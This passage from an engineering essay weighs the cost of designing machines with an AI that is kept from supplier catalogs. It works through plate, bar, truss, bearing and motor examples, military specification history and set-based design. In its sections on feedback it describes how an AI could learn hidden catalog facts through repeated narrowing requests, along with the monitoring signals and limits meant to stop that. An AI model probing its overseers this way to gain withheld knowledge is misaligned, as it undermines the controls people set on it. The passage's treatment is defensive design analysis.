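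A design built from stock sizes can fall short of the ideal in two ways. Step loss is the gap between the ideal design and the best one anyone can build from the sizes on sale, and it affects every designer. Ignorance loss is the additional loss when the designer doesn't know the sizes and the Implementer chooses the next size up to make the design buildable. Only ignorance loss is a reason not to hide the catalog from the designer.

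### A pressure vessel in sixteenths of an inch

A standard test problem for optimization software lets us measure both losses. *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) credits the problem to Sandgren, who proposed it in 1988. The task is to minimize the total cost of material, forming and welding for a steel tank that stores 750 cubic feet of air at 2,000 pounds per square inch. The tank is a cylinder with a domed head at each end. According to NEORL's *Example 7*, a tutorial for an optimization library, the shell and head thicknesses must be multiples of 0.0625 inch because rolled plate comes in those thicknesses.

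The designer chooses the shell thickness d1, the head thickness d2, the inner radius r and the length L of the cylinder, all in inches. The cost is:

`cost = 0.6224·d1·r·L + 1.7781·d2·r² + 3.1661·d1²·L + 19.84·d1²·r`

The plates must be thick enough for the radius, and the tank must hold the required volume:

`d1 ≥ 0.0193·r`

`d2 ≥ 0.00954·r`

`π·r²·L + (4/3)·π·r³ ≥ 1,296,000`

The radius and the length must each lie between 10 and 200 inches.

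If plate came in every thickness, the best design would cost about 5,885 in the problem's own units. *A multi-strategy improved gazelle optimization algorithm for solving numerical optimization* (2025) reports this cost and the design's four dimensions. *True Global Optimality of the Pressure Vessel Design Problem* (Yang, Huyck and colleagues, 2013) proves that no design can cost less than about 6,060 when plate comes only in steps of thickness. An Implementer who received the first design in the table would build the third, keeping the radius and length and rounding both plate thicknesses up to the next stock size.

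| | Any thickness allowed | Steps known in advance | First design, plates rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell thickness d1 (in) | 0.7782 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 |
| Head thickness d2 (in) | 0.3846 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| Radius r (in) | 40.32 | 42.10 | 40.32 |
| Length L (in) | 200.00 | 176.64 | 200.00 |
| 0.6224·d1·r·L | 3,905.62 | 3,760.45 | 4,077.93 |
| 1.7781·d2·r² | 1,111.87 | 1,378.69 | 1,264.64 |
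| 3.1661·d1²·L | 383.44 | 369.19 | 418.02 |
| 19.84·d1²·r | 484.40 | 551.38 | 528.09 |
| Total cost | 5,885.33 | 6,059.71 | 6,288.68 |

The step loss is 174, or 3.0% of the ideal cost. The ignorance loss is another 229, or 3.8% of what an informed designer would have paid.

Both buildable tanks use the same plate, so the added cost of not knowing stock sizes comes entirely from the tank's shape. A shell 0.8125 inch thick is strong enough for a radius of 42.1 inches. The informed designer uses that extra strength to make the tank wider, so it holds the same volume with 23 inches less length. The heads cost 114 more, but the first term of the cost formula falls by 317. In the uninformed design, the thicker plate only increases the safety margin.

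The percentages depend on the details of the problem. Raising the length limit from 200 to 240 inches changes the three costs to 5,804, 5,850 and 6,019. The step loss drops to 0.8%, because the ideal plates happen to be closer to stock sizes, and the ignorance loss drops to 2.9%.

Knowing the stock sizes also helps only if the designer searches them well. Yang and colleagues list 36 valid published results for the problem, and 21 of them cost more than the rounded-up design. Some of those probably solved versions with stricter limits on thickness, but others came from poor searches. Searches of real catalogs can also miss better parts. Paredes and colleagues reselected a spring for a displacement sensor from a catalog that engineers had already searched by hand, and the force on the fully compressed spring fell from 53 to about 25 newtons. The engineers' choice lost far more than 3.8%, although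 they may not have been trying to minimize the force.

A Design AI can reduce its ignorance loss by how it words the requirement. If it asks for a shell exactly 0.7782 inch thick, somebody has to machine down a thicker plate, which costs more and makes the tank weaker. Asking for "at least 0.7782 inch" avoids that. If the requirement gives the pressure, the volume and the three constraints, but leaves the radius and length open, the Implementer can find the 6,060 design without telling the AI anything about plate. This works for a tank standing alone in a yard, but not if the AI has already designed a cradle and pipework around a radius of 40.32 inches.

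### Twelve bars from six-metre stock

A small change in size can matter much more when the Implementer cuts parts from longer stock. Suppose a frame needs twelve steel bars, each 2.05 m long, and the supplier sells 6 m lengths. Each length yields two bars and a 1.9 m offcut, so the job takes six lengths. If the bars were 1.99 m long, each length would yield three, with 30 mm left for the saw cuts, and the job would take four lengths.

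| Bar length | Bars per 6 m length | Lengths to buy | Steel bought | Steel in the frame | Offcuts and saw cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 m | 2 | 6 | 36 m | 24.60 m | 11.40 m (32%) |
| 1.99 m | 3 | 4 | 24 m | 23.88 m | 0.12 m (0.5%) |

Making each bar 3% longer therefore means buying 50% more steel. Even 2.00 m would be too long, because each saw cut removes a few millimetres of steel.

Whether this is step loss or ignorance loss depends on why the bars are 2.05 m long. If they have to span a 2.05 m gap, it is step loss, because an informed designer would need six lengths too. If the AI chose 2.05 m because the frame had to be roughly 2 m tall, the extra two lengths are ignorance loss. The permitted relaxation field in the requirement exists for such cases. The AI can write "between 1.95 and 2.10 m, all twelve equal" there with no extra effort, and the implementer can then buy a third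 less steel.

The Implementer can sometimes waste less material without changing the design. If the supplier also sells 12 m lengths, two of those give ten of the longer bars and one 6 m length gives the other two, for 30 m in total. The 1.9 m offcuts may also be long enough for shorter parts elsewhere in the machine. A workshop that builds one frame a year will probably throw them away, while one that builds a frame every day will find a use for them.

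### Trusses, salvaged beams and chips

Structural researchers test their methods on a ten-bar truss that sticks out from a wall and carries two loads of 100,000 pounds each. No joint may move more than 2 inches, and no bar may carry more than 25,000 pounds per square inch. If each bar can have any cross-section from 0.1 square inch upwards, the lightest truss weighs about 5,061 pounds. If the bars must come from a commonly used list of 42 sizes between 1.62 and 33.5 square inches, the best known design weighs 5,491 pounds, so the step loss from being limited to listed sizes is 8.5%. Rounding every bar of the first design up to the next listed size gives 5,621 pounds, so the ignorance loss from designing without the list is only 2.4%.

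The step loss is large here mostly because the smallest size on the list is 1.62 square inches, and four of the ten bars need much less. With a finer list that starts at 0.1 square inches and then goes up in steps of half a square inch, the best known design weighs 5,067 pounds and the step loss almost disappears.

The rounded-up truss stays within its limits on stress and movement, but rounding up can still cause trouble. The truss has more bars than it needs to stand up, so the bars share the load according to their stiffness, and a thicker bar takes a larger share. The short vertical bar in the middle carries about 2,500 pounds in the ideal design and about 21,600 pounds after rounding. The bar is strong enough for this load because its cross-sectional area is now sixteen times as large, but the bolts at its ends may not be if somebody chose them for 2,500 pounds. An Implementer who rounds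 up several bars should therefore send the new sizes back for recalculation, which the change to the walkway rods in Kansas City also needed.

Knowing the stock matters even more when the steel is salvaged. A demolition contractor might have thirty beams, each 5.4 m long, and no way to get more. A designer who knows this can space the columns 5.3 m apart and use them all. If a Design AI picks a spacing of 5.5 m for no particular reason, every beam is too short, and there are no longer ones to substitute. Minimizing weight is also the wrong aim here. A used beam that is heavier than necessary may still be better than a new one, because it requires no new steel. The AI can't judge that trade-off without knowing what is in the yard, so hiding the stock list from it defeats the purpose of designing with salvaged steel.

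Chip designers, by contrast, routinely start without the parts list. Their software first simplifies the logic in the abstract, then maps it onto a cell library, the set of small ready-made circuits that a chip factory supports. For example, building "(A and B) or (C and D)" literally takes two AND cells and an OR cell, each with six transistors in the usual technology, for a total of 18. Three NAND cells, which give the opposite output to AND, do the same job with four transistors each, or 12 in total. A single cell that combines all four inputs, followed by an inverter, needs only 10.

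A designer who didn't know the library would have no reason to prefer the last version, but this hardly matters because the mapping software tries the alternatives automatically. Other software can then prove that the new circuit computes exactly what the old one did. An Implementer who swaps a conveyor bearing can check its load, life and fit, but can't prove mathematically that the conveyor will behave as before.

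### Parts that nobody can make or deliver

A part with a non-stock plate thickness or bar length can at least be built. Some requirements are much worse, and an experienced machinist usually spots them at a glance.

A twist drill cuts a hole of roughly its own diameter, and workshops keep drills in set sizes. An 8.5 mm hole needs one drill and a few seconds, while an 8.37 mm hole may need a special reamer or a slow boring operation. If the hole only has to let an 8 mm bolt through, the odd size has no benefit. A Design AI that calculates every dimension to two decimal places will produce a lot of these holes. Specifying "between 8.4 and 9 mm" instead would let the implementer use a stock drill.

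Inside corners are harder to fix with wording. A milling cutter is round, so it leaves a rounded corner with a radius at least as large as its own. A pocket 40 mm deep with 1 mm corners needs a cutter 2 mm thick that reaches 40 mm down, and such a cutter bends. For a given sideways force, the bending at the tip follows this rule:

`deflection ∝ length³ / diameter⁴`

With 5 mm corners, the cutter could be 10 mm thick and would bend 625 times less than a 2 mm cutter of the same length under the same force. An AI trained on mechanics can work that out, but it can't derive which cutters the workshop owns or whether the workshop has another process, such as spark erosion, that makes sharper corners.

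Tolerances that a workshop can't hold lead to scrap. Suppose a lathe produces shafts whose diameters scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. If the drawing allows ±0.06 mm, about 99.7% of the shafts pass. If it allows ±0.02 mm, only 68% pass, so each good shaft costs nearly 50% more, not counting the extra measuring. The Implementer can move the job to a grinding machine, which is more precise but slower. A designer who knew the lathe's precision might have asked whether the shaft's bearing needed the tighter fit.

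Requirements can also be so narrow that hardly any product meets them. Paredes and colleagues looked for a sensor spring with limits on five properties, none of them extreme, and only 14 of about 5,000 springs satisfied all five. Seven fitted the clamping pin. One more limit could easily have left none. They also complain that published methods for calculating the ideal spring never include a check that it exists.

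Delivery delay is the hardest loss to see in a drawing. A part can meet every requirement, cost a reasonable amount and take four months to arrive. If each of forty parts independently has a 95% chance of being in stock, the chance that all forty are in stock is 0.95^40, or about 13%. At 99% each, it is 67%. Informed designers raise the odds by choosing popular sizes, often out of habit. A Design AI without catalog knowledge lacks this habit, so a single unusual part will delay its machines more often.

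### What leaving out the brand can save

Leaving product names out of a requirement also has benefits, which could exceed the losses described so far. Buyers usually pay less when more firms can bid. Suppose the suppliers of a suitable motor charge prices spread evenly between $100 and $130. A designer who names one of them without comparing prices pays $115 on average. The cheapest of three suppliers charges an average of $107.50, and the cheapest of five charges $105. Going from one eligible supplier to three would save 6.5%, more than the ignorance loss on the pressure vessel.

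Written requirements also save time when a maker discontinues a part, because the buyer can start looking for a replacement the same day.

In an early use of a performance specification, the US Army bought an aircraft it could not have specified in any other way. Its Signal Corps asked for a flying machine that could carry two people with a combined weight of 350 pounds, reach 40 miles per hour and hold enough fuel for 125 miles. The few pages of requirements also included a one-hour endurance flight test and left the design to the bidders. The Wright brothers won the contract for $25,000, as U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Guide for the Preparation and Use of Performance Specifications* (1994) recounts.

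None of these benefits depends on the designer's ignorance. An engineer with the whole catalog open can still write "at least 24.3 kN" instead of a part number, and so get competition without the losses that come from not knowing stock sizes. At most, ignorance prevents favoritism. The U.S. Army Materiel Command lists requirements written around one manufacturer's product among the typical faults of specifications, and a designer who has never heard of the manufacturer won't write one on purpose.

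### The savings promised in 1994 and the savings measured

The 1994 order that pushed the US military toward performance specifications was the largest attempt to gain these benefits, so its results should show how large they are. U.S. Army Materiel Command wrote that performance specifications would reduce overall costs, and cited an American Defense Preparedness Association study which found that the military paid 30 to 50% more than commercial buyers for the same or similar products. But according to the study, laws, regulations and purchasing practices also contributed to that premium, so better specifications could have removed only part of it.

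A few months after the order, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for evidence on costs and savings. The Secretary of Defense had predicted higher costs in the first year and billions of dollars in savings after that, but according to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994), officials could not identify reliable data to support this. Of the 24 recommendations behind the reform, 14 mentioned savings or avoided costs, and only two included dollar figures. Two Army commands did report saving $42 million on testing and inspection in ten months, but most of that came from better control of the manufacturing process, which is worthwhile with any kind of specification.

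The Pentagon acknowledged that contractors' transition costs would often cancel out the short-term savings, according to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996).

Three years after the order, the armed services claimed that acquisition reform as a whole had cut the cost of 63 weapons programs by $29 billion. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1997) found that only $7.2 billion of this was a reduction in approved budgets between 1995 and 2002. Most of the rest had happened before 1995 or would not happen until after 2002. GAO also found that the estimated total costs of 33 of the programs, adjusted for inflation and the number of weapons, had risen by an average of 2% between 1993 and 1995.

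That increase doesn't prove that the reform failed. GAO warned that it couldn't separate the reform's effects from those of other changes, and that the new methods had been in use for only a few years. Some programs may also have spent their savings on something else. Still, the increase means that nobody should quote the $29 billion as a measured result.

The Air Force claimed $5.4 billion in savings on the C-17 transport aircraft. Half of that came from faster production and buying several years' aircraft at once, and reduced specifications partly explained the other half. GAO found that the estimated cost of the whole program had fallen by only $174 million, out of $43 billion.

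The Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that steers ordinary bombs, is a more favorable example for functional specifications. *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?* (McNally, 1997), an Air Force officer's research paper, lists the kit among the programs that asked for bids without citing any military specifications. The Air Force said that the price of each kit fell from $42,000 to $14,000. That two-thirds cut is far larger than any ignorance loss in this section, but it can't all be attributed to the specifications, because the program also had special relief from procurement laws and regulations.

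McNally puts the reform's early savings at over $2 billion, but he calls the figure anecdotal and says other reforms contributed. He also describes costs that a price comparison would miss. Performance specifications may require more testing, and because they leave the choice of parts to the contractor, the military can end up storing several different spares for the same job. A Design AI could cause the same problem on a smaller scale if four Implementers build ten otherwise identical conveyors with four different bearings.

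McNally reports that some program managers avoided the new rules by copying the text of a military specification into their documents without its label. Anyone checking a Design AI for compliance should likewise look for product descriptions copied in without the product's name.

Later evidence is not much more favorable. *Reforming Mil-Specs* (Lowell, Drezner and Lorell, 2001) investigated why the Navy's part of the reform had missed its budget and deadline. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, reported by Breaking Defense, found no statistically significant link between acquisition policy and the growth of unit costs. But the study looked at whole weapons programs, whose costs vary so much that a saving of a few percent on components would probably not show. The Stimson Center's *Acquisition Reform, at a Crossroads* argues that the reforms of the 1990s failed to make weapons buying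 more efficient, mainly because they weakened the rules on pricing. In 1994, for example, Congress began requiring suppliers to disclose their costs only on contracts above $500,000, up from $100,000. If Stimson is right, the pricing changes could have hidden any savings from better specifications.

The military settled on a mix of performance and detail specifications. According to the Defense Standardization Program, in 2005 it stopped requiring a waiver to cite military specifications, partly because performance requirements had become normal practice, and it kept thousands of detail specifications in use.

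Concrete is a civilian case with similar arguments. A traditional specification sets a minimum amount of cement, while a performance specification sets the strength and durability of the finished concrete and lets the producer choose the mix. If a specification calls for 350 kg of cement per cubic metre and a producer can meet the same targets with 300 kg, the producer uses 14% less cement. Calculating the saving on the whole building would also require counting the additional tests, rejected loads and repairs over the next fifty years. A durability test that takes a few weeks can miss slow damage, just as the pull tests in Boston missed creep.

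So the Pentagon's experience gives no reliable percentage to compare with the ignorance loss. Competition probably saves something on most parts, and an occasional redesign saves a great deal. But an output rule by itself would achieve most of those savings, so only the safety gain can justify the extra cost of hiding the catalog.

### From resistors to motors

The loss from not knowing stock sizes varies greatly between types of part. It is small when neighboring sizes are close together, the next size up costs about the same, and nothing else in the machine has to move. The sizes below are common, and the "needs" are illustrative.

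| Part | The design needs | The Implementer buys | What the difference costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor | 4,800 ohms | 4,750 ohms, from a series with steps of about 2.4% | Usually nothing |
| Bolt | Slightly more strength than an M8 | An M10 of the same grade, about 60% stronger | A few cents and a larger hole |
| Steel beam | 3% more bending strength than an IPE 200, a common 200 mm I-beam | An IPE 220 | 17% more steel and 20 mm more height |
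| Electric motor | 1.6 kW | 2.2 kW, the next size above 1.5 kW | A heavier motor, a thicker shaft and a new mounting |

The designer can leave the choice of resistors and bolts to the Implementer with little thought. But a bolt close to an edge can become expensive if the Implementer chooses an M10, which needs a bigger hole and more metal around it.

Rounding up to the next stock size matters more for beams, because a building contains so much steel and because 20 mm of extra height may lower a ceiling or collide with a duct. The designer could often avoid the larger beam by moving a column slightly, but would need to know that the IPE 200 was nearly strong enough.

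Motors are probably the worst of the four. In the common European frame sizes, a four-pole 1.5 kW motor has a 24 mm shaft whose center is 90 mm above the base. The 2.2 kW version has a 28 mm shaft at 100 mm. Switching to the larger motor means a new coupling, new bolt holes and a base 10 mm lower, and the conveyor doesn't need the extra power. In a drone, the heavier motor also needs a bigger battery, which is why Wilhelm and colleagues had their solver choose the motor and battery together.

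A Design AI can work out some of this from physics. The speed of an ordinary mains motor depends on the supply frequency and the number of magnetic poles, so a system that knows electromagnetism can predict that a four-pole motor on a 50 Hz supply will turn at just under 1,500 r/min. But it cannot calculate that the shaft will be 90 mm above the base. If it draws the frame first and guesses 95 mm, neither motor will line up.

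## Reporting problems back without handing over the catalog

The Implementer has searched the catalogs for the conveyor's sealed 25 mm bearing, and the best one in stock is slightly too weak. Something in the design has to change, so the Implementer needs to tell the Design AI what went wrong. The Implementer could send any of these four replies.

| Reply | What the AI can fix | What the AI learns about the market |
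|---|---|---|
| "Not available" | Whatever it guesses is the problem | Nothing in stock meets every limit at once |
| "Life falls 11% short" | The load or the speed, by the right amount | The best load rating in stock, after a short calculation |
| "A 30 mm shaft would work" | The shaft, and everything mounted on it | Bearings come with a 30 mm bore, and one of them is strong enough |
| The product page | Nearly everything, including the shoulders and seals | The maker, the part number, the price and often several similar products |

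If the Implementer reports only "not available", the design AI could easily waste a round by loosening the width limit. That looks like the easiest limit to loosen, but the wider bearing that the Implementer looked at had a lower load rating. Human designers have the same trouble with catalog software. Paredes and colleagues complain of "all or nothing" search results, so their spring selector scores how far a spring misses the limits. It measures each miss as a fraction of the limit, so the clamping-pin spring that was about 5% too stiff scored 0.051.

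"Life falls 11% short" is probably the best of the four replies. Because life depends on the cube of the load, the AI can work out that cutting the load from 2 kN to 1.92 kN would fix the problem. So would slowing the shaft from 1,500 to 1,335 r/min. But the AI can also run the calculation backwards:

`24.3 kN × (1 − 0.11)^(1/3) = 23.4 kN`

That is exactly the rating in SKF's catalog, even though the Implementer rounded the shortfall to a whole percent. If the Implementer had reported "between 5 and 15% short" instead, the AI would have known only that the rating lies between 23.0 and 23.9 kN. To be safe, it would then have had to cut the load by 5.3% instead of 3.8%, which is only slightly more.

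The suggestion of a 30 mm shaft omits the fact that the obvious bearing for it, the 6306, is 72 mm across, while the requirement allows only 65 mm. If the AI redraws the shaft and keeps the old limit, the Implementer will have to refuse again. It is usually better to report the shortfall and let the AI look for the remedy, since it may find one that doesn't involve a new pulley.

### Counting what a reply gives away

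The usual measure of information is the bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. No yes-or-no answer can carry more than one bit on average. That sounds like very little, but each answer can halve a range, and seven of them shrink a 10 mm range to less than 0.1 mm:

`10 mm / 2^7 = 0.08 mm`

Suppose the AI knows that the smallest 25 mm bearing with a load rating of 20 kN is between 60 and 70 mm across. It asks for one no larger than 65 mm, and the Implementer finds one. The AI then tries 62.5 mm, which also works, and 61.25 mm, which doesn't. After seven requests, it knows that the diameter is between 61.95 and 62.03 mm. An AI with no hidden motive would make much the same requests if it were trying to make the housing as small as possible.

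Finding the outside diameters and widths of twenty bearings this way would take 280 answers, or a little over a year at one revision per working day. If the system guesses that bearing sizes are whole millimetres, it needs only four answers for each 10 mm range and would finish in about seven months.

Most real answers carry much less than a bit of information. If the Implementer can meet 95% of requirements, a "yes" tells the AI little, and the average answer carries about 0.29 bits. An AI that is learning as fast as possible gets refused about half the time. A high refusal rate, together with limits that converge on one value, is therefore a reason to examine the AI's requests.

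Supplier names are different. Whether a bearing fits and lasts does not depend on the warehouse's address, so no number of answers about fit and life will reveal that address. In principle, 28 yes-or-no answers could identify a stock number like Rubix's 102A8923 among its 260 million possibilities, but only if the AI asked questions such as whether the number starts with something below 500, and the Implementer answered them. Drexler argues that once developers have left a set of contingent facts out of a system, suitable limits on its inputs can stop it from acquiring them later.

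That argument fails for a model that has already read the catalogs, because it may be able to identify a part from its load rating. Of the five bearings the Implementer compared, only FAG's 6305-C is rated at 26.5 kN, so reporting that figure would be almost as good as naming the product. Limits on feedback therefore achieve much less under an output rule than under a knowledge restriction.

A count of bits also doesn't measure how useful the information is. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, far fewer than 280 answers about bearings could carry, but it is much more useful to anyone trying to place an order. Developers should therefore worry more about what kind of information a reply can contain than about how much.

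### Four limits and their prices

If every task starts from the same stored state, as Drexler proposed, the AI can't build up knowledge of the catalog from the answers it gets across projects. But it also can't learn from its mistakes. It will ask for the same slightly-too-strong bearing in every conveyor, and somebody will have to report the same shortfall each time. People can add a standing note to the brief, such as "leave 15% to spare on bearing life", which reveals a little about the catalog, but deliberately.

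Information can also survive a restart in the AI's store of past designs. If a finished conveyor with a 62 mm housing goes into the store, that size is available to the AI in the next project. Drexler notes that storing designs with adjustable parameters can reduce their information content. For the conveyor, that means replacing the value of the housing bore with a parameter. The restart should wait until the task is finished, because an AI that forgets the previous round may widen a part to fix one complaint and narrow it again to fix the next.

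A cap on revision rounds limits what the AI can learn within a task. With three yes-or-no answers, it can narrow a 10 mm range only to 1.25 mm. But some parts will still have problems after the last round, and the cap will do the most harm on unusual machines, where the AI's help is most useful. A cap for the whole machine is better than a cap for each part, since most of the forty parts will need no revision and a few may need five rounds.

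Fixed fields restrict the form of the reply and leave nowhere to paste a product page. The Implementer might choose which of the requirement's eight fields was not met, then choose one of four bands for the size of the shortfall. That gives 32 possible messages, or five bits. Even if all forty parts failed three rounds in a row, the replies would carry 600 bits, about as much as one line of unformatted text.

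The form has no place for a problem nobody expected. An experienced fitter may notice that no spanner can reach a nut, or that a bearing has to go onto the shaft before the flange is welded. A box for other comments solves this if a colleague rewrites each comment in physical terms before the AI sees it. That takes time, and the colleague will occasionally miss a brand name.

The Implementer can also make the final adjustment without telling the AI, so the AI learns nothing. This works well for a housing bore that they were going to machine anyway, but badly for anything that changes how parts share a load, as in the Kansas City walkways. Either way, the AI's drawing no longer matches the conveyor, so the next revision will start from an inaccurate design.

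Fixed fields seem the best choice for most workshops. They block names and addresses with little downside, while the other limits mainly protect sizes, which would do little to help a system act in the world. The restart also has few enough drawbacks to be worth including. A strict cap makes more sense where sizes are sensitive.

### Telling the AI one number

Feedback is an inefficient way to tell the AI something the Implementer already knows. If the same fact will come up in every project, people can decide in advance how much of it to disclose.

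The pressure vessel shows how little may be enough. Its ignorance loss of 229 came from not knowing one number, the 1/16 inch step between plate thicknesses. With that number, the AI can try each thickness and find the widest tank that the plate allows:

`largest radius = shell thickness / 0.0193`

| Shell plate (in) | Largest radius (in) | Length needed (in) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7500 | 38.86 | 221 | Not allowed, since the limit is 200 |
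| 0.8125 | 42.10 | 177 | 6,060 |
| 0.8750 | 45.34 | 140 | 6,091 |

The heads use 0.4375 inch plate in both of the permitted designs. The AI would choose the middle row, which is the proven optimum, so disclosing that one number recovers the whole loss. If the AI already knew that the step was one of sixteen plausible values, the disclosure would reveal only four bits. The AI could also guess from it that the workshop buys its plate in inches and so may be in the United States.

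Plate is an easy case because its thicknesses follow a simple rule. Bearing and beam sizes don't, so the implementers would instead give the AI a list of sizes without suppliers. A list of beams might give strength, height and weight, which is all the AI needs to avoid an oversized one. The AI would learn which sizes industry makes, but someone who stole the model would gain little, because the standards that define common beams are public.

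Sharing property names and units reveals less of the catalog than sharing any list. With them, the AI can write requirements that the Implementer can check against a data sheet, as GPT-5.5 did for the drone and the line-following robot. Paredes and colleagues' specification sheet for springs could serve as a template. It lists properties such as outside diameter, stiffness and mass, with boxes for a minimum and a maximum, and an empty box means no limit. However, the AI can't tell from the names how many springs will satisfy its requirement.

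### Curves and trade-offs without products

A cost curve gives the price or weight of a typical part as its performance rises. Briat reduces a battery to a single line:

`mass in kg = energy in joules / 1,800,000`

A drone that needs 3.6 million joules therefore has to carry 2 kg of battery. This lets the AI account for a heavier frame needing a bigger battery, without revealing which batteries exist. The curve has to be realistic, though. Ordinary lithium-ion cells store roughly half as much energy per kilogram as this example assumes, so a real drone designed from this curve might not be able to take off.

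People can hide actual prices by expressing the price curve as an index, with the smallest part at 100. A smooth curve also hides the gaps between products. It would give a plausible price for a 1.6 kW motor even though the Implementer will have to buy a 2.2 kW one.

A set of best trade-offs shows the AI its options. Briat gives the example of an audio amplifier that can use either of two types of circuit. For 45 watts of output, one draws 180 watts with 0.1% distortion and the other draws 50 watts with 2%. The AI can choose between them if it knows whether the amplifier is for a recording studio or a doorbell. It learns nothing about products, because both options are types of circuit.

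Trade-offs from a real catalog reveal more. In Briat's example of three motors, a request for 1 N·m of torque returns only the lightest motor, at 0.2 kg and $30, because it beats the others on both weight and price. A request for 7 N·m returns the other two, so two requests reveal the weight and price of every motor in the catalog, though not their names. More requests would reveal the torque above which each motor no longer qualifies. People should run the query themselves, once, for the torque the machine needs, and round the results.

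### Asking for a range instead of a point

In all these methods, the AI commits to one design and then repairs it. *Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering*, in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, points out that if designers pick the wrong starting point, refining it can take a very long time and still lead to a poor design. They can instead work with a set of possible designs and gradually remove the bad ones. This also lets the Implementer do most of the removing without sending anything back to the Design AI.

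An early version of the idea came from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *Quantitative Inference in a Mechanical Design Compiler* (Ward and Seering, 1989) described a program that took a diagram of a machine and selected its parts from catalogs. Because no two motors with the same catalog number are quite identical, the program treated each number as a set of parts and described the set with ranges.

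Ranges are ambiguous because the same range can describe what a part can withstand or what it may need. In Ward and Seering's example, a motor drives an ice-cream stirrer through a gearbox that multiplies torque by between 2 and 4, depending on which gearbox the designer buys. Suppose the stirrer's requirement is "torque from 0 to 8". If more than 8 would break the stirrer, the designer must reject any motor whose torque exceeds 4, because even the weakest gearbox would double it. But if stiff ice cream may require as much as 8, the motor must be able to produce at least 2, because the strongest gearbox can only multiply its torque by 4.

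Ward and Seering solved this by labeling ranges. An "only" label means the value must stay inside the range, and an "every" label means the part must work at every value in it. The conveyor bearing's requirement contains both kinds of range. Its outside diameter must be at most 65 mm (an "only" range), and it must work at all temperatures from 0 to 40 °C (an "every" range). Human readers usually guess the right label, but a Design AI should still include it because a wrong guess would add a round of feedback.

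Ward and Seering also noticed that partial information is enough for rejecting parts but not for choosing them. Their program had no information about shape, so it could safely reject a motor with too little torque, but any motor it selected might not fit. A Design AI also lacks some of the information needed to choose a part, but it can state what would make one unacceptable. The Implementer, who has the missing information, can then choose from the parts that remain. The AI's statements stay true as the Implementer narrows the choice, so it doesn't need to keep revising them.

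*The Performance of a Mechanical Design "Compiler"* (Ward and Seering, 1989) reports tests on more than a dozen arrangements of power-transmission parts. One was a hydraulic machine with two cylinders and 4,245,696 possible combinations of parts. Connecting the components in the diagram eliminated all but 505,440 combinations before anyone entered a load. The program then took about 20 minutes to find the lowest-cost combination for the loads, using a cost function that counted price and half the weight.

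Ward and Seering judged the program more reliable than an average designer but less reliable than a very skilled one on familiar work, because skilled designers know things that catalogs leave out. They did not test the program against human designers. It could not detect vibration problems. It also failed on a car seat because it sorted values into those fixed at manufacture and those that vary in use, and the angle of the seat back fitted neither category.

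An exchange of ranges can also go on forever. Ward and Seering give the example of two equations, `x = y` and `x = 2y`, with both values starting between 0 and 1. One equation halves the range of y, then the other halves the range of x, and this repeats without ever reaching the only solution, zero. If the AI and the Implementer get into the same loop over a shaft and a motor, only a cap on the number of rounds will end it.

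### Several conveyors in one message

For the conveyor, the AI could send three designs together. One would keep the 25 mm shaft but carry 5% less load, another would have a 30 mm shaft and room for a 72 mm bearing, and the third would use a roller bearing. The Implementer builds whichever they can buy parts for. The AI gets at most 1.6 bits of information if they report their choice, and none if they don't.

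A range can cover many more cases than three designs, but the AI has to make sure every case works. If ten dimensions can each vary between two limits, there are 1,024 combinations of extremes to check, and the worst case may lie between them. The design also has to leave room for the largest permitted part. A shaft that suits any bearing between 15 and 20 mm wide will be 5 mm longer than necessary if the Implementer buys a 15 mm one.

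The two approaches can work together. *New Conventions* (Page, Seering and colleagues, 2024) describes the early design of the US Navy's next destroyer. The team kept sets of options open but also worked out individual designs to see how the options fitted together. An Implementer could narrow the AI's ranges to one set of real parts and then ask for a final check. That check would reveal the parts' dimensions to the AI unless people ran it themselves.

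### Evidence from ships and factories

Studies of set-based design are mostly favorable but weak. Toche, Pellerin and Fortin (2020), in *Set-based design*, found 154 relevant publications from three decades of research, but only 36 of them reported practical applications. They also warned that the cost of carrying many alternatives far into a project could outweigh the benefit.

*Point-Based versus Set-Based Design Methods for Robust Ship Design* (Gray, Rigterink and Mullican) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Two teams designed an imaginary warship to the same requirements, which the researchers changed twice during the work. The team that kept a set of options open ended with a cheaper and less risky ship than the team that refined a single design. Each method had only one team, so the difference may have come from the people rather than the method.

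Raudberget (2010), in *Practical Applications of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering in Industry*, followed four companies that tried the method on real products. Participants said that it improved innovation, product cost and performance, but that development cost slightly more and took longer. All four companies planned to use it again where appropriate. The participants had just put effort into a new method, which may have biased them in its favor, though they did report its drawbacks.

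The extra time may be worth spending if it prevents later changes. Kennedy, Sobek and Kennedy argue in *Reducing Rework by Applying Set-Based Practices Early in the Systems Engineering Process* that redoing work late in a product's life is far more expensive than doing design work early. A Design AI strengthens that argument because it can produce a second or third design for very little money. The extra designs mainly take up the time of the people who read them.

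Some evidence also supports commenting on several designs at once. In an experiment on advertisements, *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results* (2010) compared people who received feedback after each design with people who received it on three designs together and then on two more. The second group produced better and more varied advertisements. Part of the reason may have been emotional, since nearly half of the people who got feedback one design at a time reacted badly to criticism and nobody in the other group did. That reason presumably doesn't apply to an AI.

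None of this research hid a catalog from the designers or counted how much information passed between them, but Page and colleagues list less frequent communication as a feature of set-based work, which is what a Design AI needs. They also say refining a single design can be enough when requirements are stable and everyone understands the technology. A warehouse conveyor fits that description fairly well, so one design and one round of feedback may take less work than a full set of designs.

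### What to disclose for each kind of part

How little the Implementer can disclose depends on how far apart the sizes are and how much of the machine has to move when one changes. The choices below are judgments, not results from a trial. In each case, the Implementer should first try a design without the disclosure if a failed attempt would waste little.

| Part | Least disclosure that makes a buildable design likely | Reason |
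|---|---|---|
| Resistor or small bolt | None | The next size up costs almost nothing |
| Steel plate | The step between thicknesses | The AI can fit the shape to the plate |
| Bar cut to length | The stock length and the width of a saw cut | The AI can choose lengths that leave little waste |
| Steel beam | A list of strengths, heights and weights, without makers | The sizes are far apart and follow no simple rule |
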